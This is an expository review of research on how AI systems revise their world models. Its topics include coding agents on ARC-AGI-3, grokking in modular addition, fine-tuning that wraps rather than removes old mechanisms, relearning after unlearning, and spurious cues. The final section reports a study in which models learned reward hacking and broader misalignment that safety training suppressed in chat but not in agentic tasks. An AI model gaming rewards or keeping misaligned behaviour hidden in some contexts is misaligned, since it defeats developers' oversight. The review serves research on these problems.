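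Suppose the agent has pushed a door eight times, and it opened four times. The estimated probability of opening is 5/10, so the entropy is 1 and the total is 8 × 1 = 8. Suppose also that the agent held a key on exactly the four pushes that worked. Splitting the record by "key held" gives two groups of four pushes, and all the pushes in a group had the same result. The estimated probability of that result is 5/6 in each group, so the entropy is 0.65 and the total falls to 2 × 4 × 0.65, or about 5.2. The total stays above zero because four pushes are weak evidence.

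| How the system groups the eight pushes | Total unexplained entropy |
|---|---|
| All together | 8 |
| By floor color, if the door opened on half the pushes for each color | 8 |
| Each push on its own | about 7.3 |
| By whether the agent held a key | about 5.2 |

The third row shows the oddities learner's approach, which makes a separate entry for every case. It lowers the total only a little, because one push tells the system little about the next. It also fails a second requirement. The system accepts a new variable of this kind only if it reduces the average entropy by at least 0.05 and produces at least one group of three or more observations, 95% of which had the same result. The key passes easily. Both parts of the test favor a new variable over a list of exceptions.

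High entropy doesn't show what is wrong. The agent may have missed the key, put two different kinds of door in one category, or lost track of which door was which. The system has to try a specific change and check it by replay. In a game with real chance, a system using this method would also keep looking for causes of random outcomes, so Courtis and colleagues restrict their claims to games without chance.

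On the 25 public games, the full system scored 78.4% and completed 160 of 183 levels. Without the uncertainty layer, it scored 58.2% and completed 126 levels. In a shorter comparison with 400 actions per game, the full system scored 66.0% and the version without the layer scored 53.0%. A version that instead sometimes explored objects at random scored 39.5%.

Much of the loss came from agents that kept rearranging things they already understood. In one game, the agent without the layer recorded at step 928 that an arrangement had failed to win. Its notes at step 972 show that it had built the same kind of arrangement again, despite having recorded the failure.

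Claude Opus 4.8 by itself scores 1.5%, but this figure may not be directly comparable because it may come from games other than the public ones. Courtis and colleagues list it beside a score of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI, 7.8% is that model's official benchmark score, and the same test software gave it 13.3% on the public games. The gap is far too large for a difference in games to explain, but the comparison between 78.4% and 58.2% is more direct.

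### What a revision changes in the code

Courtis and colleagues also studied how much code a revision changes, using one game with many interacting parts. They compared the full system, which could organize its code in any way, with two restricted versions. One had to put all the game's rules into a single large function, and the other had to keep separate rules for each type of object.

They looked at three kinds of change. In the first, sliding doors began to move at right angles to their old direction. In the second, later levels introduced new objects and relations. In the third, the timer that governs the whole game counted down on every third move instead of every second. The table gives the average number of lines each version changed, with the share of the program rewritten in brackets.

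| Change to the game | Full system | One large function | Separate rules by object type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors slide in a new direction | 4.8 (0.8%) | 314.4 (45.8%) | 229.6 (27.5%) |
| New objects and relations | 107.5 (25.9%) | 115.7 (30.6%) | 146.3 (34.0%) |
| Slower timer | 100.3 (15.8%) | 163.7 (23.9%) | 145.1 (17.4%) |

The number of lines an edit changes is a poor guide to how deeply it changes the model of the game. The full system changed how every sliding door moves by editing about five lines, while the version with one large function rewrote almost half its program to fit the same evidence. The slower timer could in principle have required only replacing a 2 with a 3, yet even the full system changed about 100 lines on average. These numbers depend partly on how well the earlier code was organized and partly on how much else Claude chose to rewrite. The full system's advantage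 is clear only for the doors, since the differences in lines changed for the timer are small enough to be chance.

A better test of a program is whether it predicts new moves. Courtis and colleagues gave each version of the system the same record of 757 actions, then tested the resulting programs on 100,000 moves by a random player. A prediction counted as correct only if it got every object right. The full system was right 83.9% of the time, compared with 73.2% for the version with one large function, 71.6% without the uncertainty layer, 66.9% without the English notes, and 64.4% for the version with separate rules by type. The exact order is uncertain because each version had only five runs and results varied widely between them. But the loop accepts a program only when it reproduces its whole history, and these programs still got 16% to 36% of the new moves wrong, so fitting past data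 could not show which program was right, as with the fan and load rules.

Courtis and colleagues don't give the same measurement for the five-line repair. They report that the full system predicted unseen moves in the changed game better after the repair, but without a figure it is hard to know how completely those five lines captured the doors' new behavior.

The English notes also helped the system revise its model with fewer actions during play. The full system needed 217 actions on average to clear the first three levels of the game, compared with 438 for a version that couldn't keep explanations between rounds. Both versions had the old code, but only the full system had a record of which explanations it had already rejected and why.

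### A model that grows and shrinks

A program can also grow and shrink as the agent learns. In *Continual Learning and Refinement of Causal Models Through Dynamic Predicate Invention*, Crespo-Fernández, Ray and colleagues (2026) built an agent that writes its model as rules in formal logic, without a language model. They tested it in MiniHack, a collection of small grid worlds, on a task where the agent has to reach a goal without walking into lava.

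When something happens that the agent's rules did not predict, it adds rules that would explain the change, and when its rules predict something that does not happen, it deletes the rules responsible. In the run that Crespo-Fernández and colleagues plotted, the model's size jumped after unpredicted events and dropped sharply after false predictions. By step 23, the model had settled at 43 rules and its prediction error had fallen to zero.

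Of those 43 rules, 28 define new concepts. In logic, a *predicate* is a property or relation, such as "is next to", and *predicate invention* means defining a new one from those the agent already has. The agent invented a predicate that corresponds roughly to "moving" and used it in the rules for changing position and for dying in lava. Correcting its definition would therefore change both predictions.

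This partly meets the challenge King describes, of a machine inventing concepts its designers did not specify. The designers still supplied the basic predicates and the templates for combining them, so the agent can invent only what those can express. Within those limits it learned quickly, reaching the goal on its second attempt, while a standard neural network learner needed 129. The model it learned on a 10-by-10 grid also worked on a larger grid without further learning. The larger grid was an unseen case, but a mild one because only the size had changed.

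The record of growth and pruning comes from a single run. It is also hard to tell from the number of rules alone what kind of revision an agent made. A model can shrink because the agent replaced ten exceptions with one general rule, or because lava in an unusual place led it to delete a good rule.

### Replacing special cases with shared rules

When exceptions pile up in a program, the agent can be asked to simplify them. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes an agent, based on OpenAI's coding tool Codex, that had to keep a Python model of the game, check it against past observations, and repeatedly replace special cases with simpler shared rules. With GPT-5.5, the agent solved 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58.1%.

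That design combined several ideas, so its score could not show which of them helped. In July 2026 Rodionov finished a second study, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, which added them one at a time. The textual variant only had to describe its model in words, although it could still write and run small scripts. The executable variant also had to maintain the model as a program. The simplification variant also received prompts, between stretches of play, to remove distinctions the evidence did not require and to replace case-by-case behavior with shared rules. The verification variant had all of this, plus a fixed code layout and tools for replaying the history exactly.

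Rodionov ran each variant with two models, at two levels of reasoning effort. "Xhigh" is the greater effort.

| Model and effort | Textual | Executable | Simplification | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% | 33.5% | 30.6% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.4, xhigh | 40.7% | 44.7% | 53.1% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% | 51.2% | 58.4% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 72.5% | 69.7% | 73.1% | 74.8% |

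Asking for shared rules raised scores by 3 to 8 points over the executable variant in three settings and lowered them by about 3 points in the weakest. Rodionov suggests that repeated rewriting can damage a model that is not yet stable. This seems plausible, because an agent that merges two special cases too early may replace two correct rules with one wrong one.

The evidence is limited, though, because each variant played each game only once per setting. In one game, with GPT-5.5 at xhigh effort, the verification variant scored 4.8% and the simplification variant 100%. That difference alone changes the 25-game average by nearly 4 points, more than the gap between the two variants in that setting. Game scores also measure the prompts' effect on the programs only indirectly. An agent can play better because its rules have become more general or because the extra prompts gave it more time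 to think.

Requiring a program did not reliably help either. With GPT-5.5, the textual variant beat the executable one at both levels of effort. Using a stronger model or more effort often made more difference than the choice of variant. The verification variant ranked first in all four settings, but it used roughly two to three times the computing resources of the textual variant.

Rodionov then repeated the comparison between the textual and verification variants with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, for which the public games were too easy to be much of a test. At xhigh effort, the verification variant completed all 183 levels and scored 99.0%, against 92.3% for the textual variant. At maximum effort, both completed every level, and verification scored 98.8% against 96.0% for textual. The textual variant used 41% fewer actions than the human baseline, without maintaining a program. Rodionov hid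 the games' names from the agent, but GPT-5.6 Sol was released after the public games, so its training data may have included them.

### Whether the agent acts from its program

Rodionov's first agent had a tool that ran a plan in the model and in the real game at the same time, and stopped at the first difference. The agent could also ignore the tool and send moves straight to the game. In the later study the tool was still there, but no prompt mentioned it, and the controlling software did not check how the agent's programs contributed to its moves. Comparing two versions of such a program therefore does not show whether either produced the next action. The good results of the textual variant make it a serious possibility that neither did, since they show that a capable agent can choose its moves well without maintaining a program.

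OPINE-World's actions depend more on the program. Once it has completed a level, its planner can search the program for a route to a reward, and the system checks every step against the game. But for exploratory moves, Claude also relies on the English notes and the tally. A change in the program is therefore good evidence that the planned moves have changed, but weaker evidence about the exploratory ones.

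Agents that write readable programs still do well on games they could not have seen. Tufa Labs won first place in an ARC Prize competition round that closed at the end of June 2026, with a small open model that plays by writing and running Python. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Tufa Labs later won the year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.6%.

The highest scores come from systems whose models are harder to inspect. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports GPT-6 Astra's September results on the unpublished "semi-private" games. Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% with software that also preserved its private reasoning between moves. It represented the games as logical rules, using a shorthand it had developed to track the state and plan. By December its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100% with preserved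 reasoning and 70.3% under the standard setup, where Faisal puts Claude Fable 5.2 first with 81.2%. Astra's rules may be as orderly as a Python program, but the preserved reasoning is opaque to the testers, so nobody outside OpenAI can compare all of it before and after a failed prediction.

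## A small network whose algorithm has been worked out

Researchers can read the Python program that a game-playing agent writes, but a neural network's rule is encoded in thousands or billions of weights. They must work out the network's mechanism before they can tell whether it has changed. They have done this most completely for small networks that learn *modular addition*, or clock arithmetic.

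A 3-hour meeting that starts at 10 o'clock ends at 1, because the count starts again after 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained networks to do the same kind of addition on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. On this clock, 100 + 50 is 37, because 150 is 37 more than 113. They trained the networks on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested them on the rest. Each number reaches the network as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 51 comes after 50. A network can get every training pair right by memorizing the answers, but that won't help it with the unseen pairs.

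Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported, in *Grokking*, that a network's accuracy on unseen examples can rise from chance to perfect long after it has fitted its training examples. They called this *grokking*. In the networks that Nanda and colleagues trained, accuracy on the training pairs soon reached 100%. Accuracy on the unseen pairs stayed low for about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, and then rose to nearly 100%.

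### Adding by rotation

Nanda and colleagues studied one of these networks in detail, a small transformer, which is the type of network behind today's language models. They found that it places each number on a circle and adds by rotating. On an ordinary clock, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90 degrees. Their sum is 390 degrees, the same direction as 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock.

The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, so it needs a way to get the cosine and sine of a sum. Two trigonometric identities provide this:

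cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 10 and 3 on the ordinary clock, the first identity gives 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87, which is the cosine of 30 degrees. The network then gives every possible answer a score. If the answer's angle is z, the score is

cos(x + y − z) = cos(x + y) cos z + sin(x + y) sin z

This is highest, at 1, when z points in the same direction as x + y, which happens only for the right answer.

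With 113 numbers on one circle, the right answer would score 1 and the answers next to it 0.998, which is almost as high. The network therefore uses five circles. They hold the same numbers in different orders, so an answer that is close to the right one on one circle is usually far from it on another. On the first circle, adding 1 to a number moves it 14/113 of a full turn, and on the others it moves 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113. Nanda and colleagues call 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 the network's key frequencies. If all five circles count equally, the right answer gets a total score of 5 and no wrong answer gets more than 2.6.

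To check that the network used these circles, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of its output. Removing any one key frequency made the predictions much worse. When they removed everything except the key frequencies, the network's *loss*, a measure of its error, fell by 70%.

### Watching the algorithm form

Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, so they could use two measures to look for it earlier in training. *Restricted loss* is the network's error when only the key frequencies are kept in its output. It falls as the circles become able to produce the right answers by themselves. *Excluded loss* is the network's error on the training pairs when the key frequencies are removed from its output. It rises as the network starts to depend on the circles for answers it already gets right.

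| Epochs | Loss on training pairs | Loss on unseen pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Stays low | Stays high | Starts to fall | Rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Stays low | Falls suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

For 8,000 epochs, the network gave the same correct answers to the training pairs while the way it produced them changed. This change did not show in its accuracy, which jumped on unseen pairs only later, as the network lost its memorized answers.

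Nanda and colleagues attribute both steps to *weight decay*, a training rule that keeps shrinking the weights. The circles need smaller weights than a memorized list does, so weight decay favors them. The networks did not grok without weight decay or a similar penalty. Grokking is a well-demonstrated change of mechanism, but a failed prediction did not cause it. Every answer in the training data was correct, so nothing contradicted the network.

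*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, defines a *progress measure* as a quantity that tracks a mechanism as it forms, before the model's behavior changes. Researchers usually derive the measure from the finished mechanism and then apply it to earlier stages of training, so it is more useful for explaining a change than for predicting one. The review also describes Varma and colleagues' explanation of grokking as a competition between a memorizing mechanism and a more efficient general one. Their account correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned the rule goes back to memorizing when it is trained further on too little data.

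Newer methods need less advance knowledge of the answer. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) describes an automated search that found rotation in networks trained on modular addition without being designed to look for circles. The part of the network that performed the rotation formed at grokking. After the network had learned to add, this part kept growing if weight decay continued but stayed compact if the researchers switched it off.

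*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (Swaroop, 2026) suggests that part of the general rule is already present when a network has just memorized its training pairs. Swaroop trained simpler networks on a 97-hour clock and examined them at that stage, when they got none of the unseen pairs right. Swaroop measured the main frequency of each neuron's weights and the position of its wave, then built new networks from perfect waves with those frequencies and positions. The rebuilt networks got 85% of the unseen pairs right. When Swaroop did the same with random weights, the results were no better than guessing.

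The memorizing networks therefore already contained most of what the rule needed, although Swaroop supplied the clean waves that made it work. *Where Grokking Happens* (2026) reports a compatible finding that grokking in small transformers recoded a circuit (a group of parts that work together on a computation) already spread across the network, and it rules out a switch from one module to another. "Reorganization" may therefore describe grokking better than "replacement".

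### Training on wrong answers

Contradicting data arises in this case only when researchers put wrong answers into the training set. In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained networks on half of the pairs from a 97-hour clock and replaced 35% of the answers with random numbers, which made about 1,650 of the roughly 4,700 examples wrong.

Without weight decay, a network learned nearly all of the training answers, including the wrong ones, and still got nearly all of the unseen pairs right. It held both a general rule and a long list of exceptions.

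Doshi and colleagues then scored each neuron by how periodic its weights were, since the general rule relies on regular waves. The neurons fell into two groups, with high and low scores. When the researchers removed neurons one at a time, starting with the least periodic, the network gradually lost the wrong answers it had memorized, but its accuracy stayed high on the unseen pairs and on the training pairs with correct answers. When they started with the most periodic neurons instead, the network got worse at the unseen pairs and kept its memorized wrong answers.

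With strong weight decay, the network first fitted all the training answers, including the wrong ones, then dropped these exceptions later in training. Its training accuracy fell suddenly to about 65% because it had begun giving the true sum for pairs whose training answer was wrong. The same contradicting data can therefore leave a network with hundreds of exceptions or with none, depending on how strongly training penalizes large weights.

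These experiments provide little evidence about structural revision in response to contradiction. The wrong answers were random, so there was no better rule to find. They were also in the training set from the beginning, so the network had not learned the rule before encountering them. Fine-tuning, covered in the next section, does train an already trained network on new data, but it often leaves the old mechanism in place.

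Rule neurons and exception neurons are also less separate than they first appeared. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) used a more common type of neuron and trained networks on data in which up to 80% of the answers were wrong. With that many wrong answers, the networks did badly on unseen pairs, but their accuracy became nearly perfect when Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights. Removing whole neurons helped much less, which suggests that many neurons carried parts of both the rule and the exceptions.

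Swaroop found an even larger gap between what a network contained and how it behaved. With 30% of the training answers wrong, the networks got only 0.40% of the unseen pairs right, which is worse than guessing. Networks rebuilt from the original networks' frequencies and wave positions got 95.8% right. Judging by their answers alone, the original networks seemed to have only memorized.

Both methods depend on knowing what kind of rule to look for. Swaroop also tried networks with a different type of neuron, called tanh. These networks had learned to add almost perfectly, but the rebuilt versions scored about 1% because the waves in these networks lined up slightly differently. Failing to extract a rule is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't have one.

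### The Clock and the Pizza

Two networks can both add perfectly using different algorithms. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the name "Clock" to the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found, and describes a second one, the "Pizza". Both begin by placing the numbers on circles. The Clock adds the two angles, which requires the network to multiply values together. The Pizza takes the point halfway between the two numbers and determines which slice of the circle it falls in.

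On a clock face, 12 + 2, 11 + 3 and 9 + 5 all come to 2 o'clock. The halfway points for these pairs all lie on the line through 1 and 7. Halfway points for pairs with a different sum lie on a different line, so the line gives the answer. The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The point halfway between 10 and 4 is the center of the clock, and so is the point halfway between 9 and 3, although the sums differ. Networks that use the Pizza algorithm avoid this problem by combining several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't on another.

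This weakness leaves a trace in the scores. For one circle, the two algorithms score an answer with angle z as follows:

Clock: cos(x + y − z)

Pizza: |cos((x − y)/2)| × cos(x + y − z)

The extra factor in the Pizza's score shrinks toward zero as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. Zhong and colleagues used this to define *distance irrelevance*, which runs from 0 to 1 and is low when the score of the right answer depends heavily on the gap between the two numbers. Their other measurement, *gradient symmetricity*, compares how the output responds to small changes in the first number's representation and in the second's. The Pizza averages the two numbers, so it responds to both in the same way, whereas the Clock generally responds to them differently.

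| | Network without adjustable attention | Standard transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99% | 33% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Zhong and colleagues' diagnosis | Pizza | Clock |

*Attention* is the part of a transformer that controls how much each input contributes to the result. Zhong and colleagues also trained many networks between these two designs. As attention became more adjustable, the measurements shifted from Pizza to Clock, and some networks seemed to combine the two. Only about a third of the one-layer networks met the paper's strict criterion for arranging their numbers in circles. The rest added correctly by methods the paper left for later study.

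Later work disputes how different the two algorithms are. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that both follow one plan, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem's way of identifying a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. In the networks, each frequency picks out a group of plausible answers that lie close together on its circle, and only the right answer is in every group. The number of frequencies a network needs grows slowly, with the logarithm of the size of the clock, which helps explain why a handful is enough for 113 numbers.

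Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, reexamined the networks that Zhong and colleagues had released. In the supposed Clock network, the neurons after the attention step had the same flat, disc-shaped pattern as in the Pizza network. The team then trained 703 networks of each design and found nearly the same pattern in both designs. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in these networks. They also found that neither of Zhong and colleagues' measurements always separates the two designs.

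That last finding is weaker than it sounds, because a network's design is not the same as its algorithm, and some networks with adjustable attention may have learned the Pizza. The two designs also still differed clearly on average, especially in gradient symmetricity. The disc-shaped pattern is more direct evidence, and it makes the original sharp division hard to maintain.

The disagreement is partly about how much detail counts as the algorithm. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) distinguishes an algorithm, the procedure a network follows, from a circuit, the way its neurons carry out that procedure. In its experiments, the same wave-based procedure occupied a small group of neurons or nearly all of them, depending on the training method. A change in which neurons carry out the procedure therefore isn't enough to show a structural revision. A later section discusses whether a recovered algorithm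 is ever the only correct description.

### Looking for the same algorithm in language models

Large language models also seem to add with waves. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that three of them represent numbers on a helix, a circle stretched out along a line. Position along the line represents a number's size, and position around the circles represents repeating features such as its last digit. In the model studied most closely, layers 14 to 18 combine the two numbers' helices into one for their sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn that into an answer. The paper identifies this as the Clock algorithm. It studied finished models, so it does not show whether they added differently earlier in training.

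Wave patterns in how a model represents numbers don't prove that it uses them to add. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds these patterns in many different language models. But in models trained only on addition, whether the patterns appeared depended on how the software split numbers into pieces of text. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, cites evidence that language models also use separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, so a model may use more than one procedure to produce a single answer.

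The stronger test is still to remove the waves and see what happens, as Nanda and colleagues did. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) applies this test to models that learned modular arithmetic in two artificial languages. Five wave components were enough to preserve a model's answers and were necessary for it to perform well. The paper cautions that this doesn't show the model uses the same frequencies, or the same complete circuit, in both languages.

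## Networks retrained to behave differently

In the modular addition experiments, networks changed their algorithm while training on one fixed dataset. Developers more often take a network that already works and train it further on a smaller, targeted dataset, which is called *fine-tuning*. To remove a behavior, they use data in which answers that training once rewarded now count as errors.

Retraining may stop the old behavior, but that doesn't show what happened to the mechanism behind it. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) distinguish three possibilities. The network may have deleted the old capability, started relying on a different one it already had, or kept the old capability and learned a small transformation of its output, which they call a *wrapper*. A wrapper is close to an exception, since the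 old procedure still runs and a small addition corrects the result.

### Counting the wrong letter

Jain and colleagues worked with networks whose capabilities they knew. They compiled some of them with Tracr, a software library that translates a short program into the weights of a transformer. They also trained small transformers on strings from an artificial grammar. Both kinds could count how often the letter a occurs in a string, and the researchers then fine-tuned them to count b instead.

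In some of the fine-tuning data, every string contained one more b than a. A network could therefore count the a's as before and add 1. For a string with three a's and four b's, this gives the right answer, 4. For a string with three a's and nine b's, it still gives 4 instead of 9.

Networks whose original training had very rarely included counting b's used this shortcut and did well only on strings that fit the pattern. Networks that had been trained more on counting b's also did well on other strings, as long as some of the fine-tuning strings broke the pattern.

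To examine the networks that used the shortcut, Jain and colleagues looked for the neurons whose removal would most improve counting a's. After gentle fine-tuning, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the old skill and made the new one worse. They also trained *probes*, simple classifiers that predict a quantity from a network's internal activity. In most cases the probes could still predict the number of a's, with much the same pattern across the layers as before fine-tuning.

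A probe shows only that the information is present, and the network may not be using it. The pruning result is stronger evidence because pruning changed what the network did. The search for neurons to delete was aimed at restoring the old skill, so it was a mild kind of training. But deleting a dozen neurons seems unlikely to build a counting procedure from nothing.

The wrapper finding depends on the learning rate (the size of each training step). The researchers fine-tuned at a tenth or a hundredth of the average rate used in the original training. At the higher rate, the probes were less able to recover the old count from networks with little training on b's. One compiled network kept attending to the a's after most kinds of fine-tuning, and its attention changed only when the rate was higher and the data contained no shortcut.

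### The relearning test

Jain and colleagues then trained the fine-tuned networks to count a's again. This *relearning test* briefly retrains a network on an old behavior to see whether it returns faster than a new one would be learned. Networks with plenty of earlier practice counting b's could count a's well again within 100 to 1,000 training steps, while those with little practice took about 3,000. A control network, which had originally learned to count b's, needed 4,500 steps and succeeded only at the higher learning rate.

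The idea comes from memory experiments that the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus published in 1885. He memorized lists of nonsense syllables, waited until he could no longer recite them, and learned them again. He measured how much he had retained by the share of the original learning time he saved when relearning them. By a similar calculation, the slower networks in the counting experiment saved a third of the control's 4,500 steps, and the faster ones saved 78% to 98%.

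Research on conditioning gives a second reason to doubt that a behavior is gone just because it has stopped. A rat that has learned to fear a tone in one chamber will lose the fear if it hears the tone many times in another chamber without a shock. When it returns to the first chamber, the fear often comes back. Psychologists call this renewal, and many conclude that the rat kept the old association and learned a second one that depends on where it is.

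Jain and colleagues also tried the relearning test on small language models that write children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. Two of their three fine-tuning methods left twists in 31% to 69% of stories, so retraining had little to restore. The third brought twists down to 12%, the same level as a control model that had never trained on stories with twists.

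| Steps of training to write twists | Model fine-tuned to stop writing twists | Model that had never seen twists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

The fine-tuned model was well ahead for the first 300 steps. But nearly all the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each was calculated from a small number of stories.

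The test's main weakness is that a network can relearn quickly by using generally useful features, even if nothing specific to the old behavior has survived. A model trained on thousands of stories has learned features for characters, expectations and surprises, all of which help with twists.

Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) prove in *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* that the same training step can change two networks' outputs by different amounts, even if the networks agreed on every answer beforehand, because they represent the inputs differently. As a simple example, suppose one network represents an input with a feature of strength 1 and multiplies it by a weight of 2, while another has a feature of strength 2 and a weight of 1. Both output 2. A training step changes each weight in proportion to the feature's strength, and the new weight is multiplied by the feature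 again, so the output changes in proportion to the strength squared. If the step lowers the first network's output to 1.9, it lowers the second's to 1.6. The speed of relearning therefore depends on how strongly a network represents the features a task needs, wherever those features came from.

The natural control is a network trained from scratch without the behavior. Researchers in *machine unlearning*, who try to remove the influence of particular training data from a finished model, use such networks as their standard. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) reports that after ordinary unlearning, language models quickly relearned what had been removed. A new network trained from random weights to imitate an unlearned model behaved the same way but relearned substantially more slowly. This is good evidence that the unlearned model's weights had kept something its behavior did not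 show.

Slow relearning is harder to interpret. *UNO* (2025) compared unlearned image generators with controls retrained without the forgotten images. Every unlearned model recovered more than the control on a dataset of faces, as one would expect if traces remained, but less on handwritten digits. A lack of traces cannot explain the digit result, because the control had none either, so unlearning had probably made the models worse at learning digits of that kind.

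In a stricter version of the test, researchers retrain the network on text that does not contain the answers. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) used a model that had learned about 200 fictitious authors and then unlearned ten of them. They trained it on questions asking for the full names of other authors, and it began to give the forgotten names again. General features can't explain this, because skill with biographies would not let a model guess that a particular invented author is called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti.

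Whether relearning worked depended on the choice of text. With one unlearning method, training on other facts about the forgotten authors restored nothing, even though these examples included their names. Training on questions with the same sentence form but about different authors restored the names after a few steps. One failed attempt at relearning is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

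Yoon and colleagues also reexamined *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark on which models had recovered more forgotten knowledge when retrained on text closer to the forgotten topic. The sets of text differed in size, so some models had received more training steps than others. With equal numbers of steps, most of the advantage of closer text disappeared, and in a test on Harry Potter trivia, even "Lorem ipsum" filler text restored about as much knowledge as text about Harry Potter.

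Relearning tests can also give different results from other tests. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes an internal readout that detects knowledge a model is concealing. After unlearning, the readout detects no more knowledge of the unlearned facts than of facts the model never knew, yet light fine-tuning can bring some of that knowledge back.

### Networks that rely on a false cue

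Developers sometimes want to change what a network bases its answers on, even though most of the answers are already right. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) trained networks to sort photographs into ten classes. They added a small box to some of the training images, and the box's position indicated the class. The networks learned to use the box, which is easier to recognize than the objects in the photographs. The researchers then fine-tuned the networks on 2,500 images without boxes and tested them on images in which the box and the photograph could be changed separately.

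The table shows results for networks whose original training set had boxes in 60% of its images. In the last row, a "correct" answer is the class the box indicates, so a network that doesn't use the box should score about 10%.

| Test images | Ordinary fine-tuning | Connectivity-based fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7% | 74.1% |
| Box in the position for the right class | 98.4% | 71.5% |
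| Box in a random position | 23.6% | 73.4% |
| Box kept, photograph swapped | 83.4% | 8.8% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the networks did well on clean images, so a developer who tested only those would conclude that the problem was solved. But the networks still followed the box whenever there was one. The clean images had trained them to recognize photographs but not to ignore boxes, because an image without a box doesn't contradict the rule "the box gives the class", just as presses with the fan off could not contradict a rule about the fan.

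In a second test, Lubana and colleagues blended the weights of two networks and measured the error of the blended networks. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the lists of all the weights in each network, a blend is (1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂, and moving t from 0 to 1 traces a straight path between them. Two networks can do the same thing with their neurons in a different order, and blending them would produce a useless network, so the researchers also tried reordering the neurons to match before blending.

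They conjecture that if the error still rises to a peak along the path, the two networks must rely on different mechanisms. Their experiments fit this conjecture. After fine-tuning at small or medium learning rates, there was no peak between the old and new networks, and both used the box to classify images. A high learning rate produced a peak, and the new network ignored the box. A peak also appeared when every original training image had contained a box. Those networks had learned nothing about the photographs, so they needed a new mechanism to classify clean images.

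A straight path with low error between two networks doesn't prove that they share a mechanism, since networks with different mechanisms can sometimes have one too. Curved paths don't reveal whether mechanisms match either, because the researchers easily found ones with low error between networks that used the box and networks that didn't.

"Mechanism" also has a narrower meaning here than in the modular addition studies. Lubana and colleagues count two networks as mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave their performance intact. By that definition, two networks could count as similar even if one adds with the Clock algorithm and the other with the Pizza algorithm.

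Connectivity-based fine-tuning, the method in the table's last column, turns the path test into a training goal. It rewards the network for having a peak in error on the straight path back to its old weights, and for giving each class the same average representation with and without boxes. Unlike ordinary fine-tuning on clean data, it needs some images with boxes. It worked very well with ten classes, but with 100 classes and boxes in 90% of the training images, the networks still followed the box in 46% of cases when the photograph was swapped.

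A network may have to learn something new to get rid of a shortcut. Dolgova and colleagues prove this for a simple network trained on data that contain a shortcut and a more complex pattern. The complex pattern predicts the right label in most of the data and the wrong one in a small group. The inputs are scaled so that these two effects cancel, and the network therefore learns only the shortcut. If the researchers delete the small group and train from scratch, the complex pattern becomes useful and eventually dominates.

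One unlearning method trained the finished network on random labels for the deleted group. When that group was small, this left the network relying mainly on the shortcut. Another method increased the network's error on the group and reached the new solution, but it could take almost as long as retraining.

### Safety training that holds in some contexts only

Language models show a similar pattern when developers try to train out bad behavior. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a November 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. The models in the study had learned *reward hacking*, or getting a high score in training without doing the task properly. They also became *misaligned* more broadly, acting against their developers' intentions in situations unrelated to the hacking.

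Anthropic's researchers then gave the models standard safety training, which rewards responses based on human preferences, using chat-like prompts. The misalignment disappeared on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model worked as an agent. The safety training had discouraged the behavior in conversation but had not covered agentic tasks.

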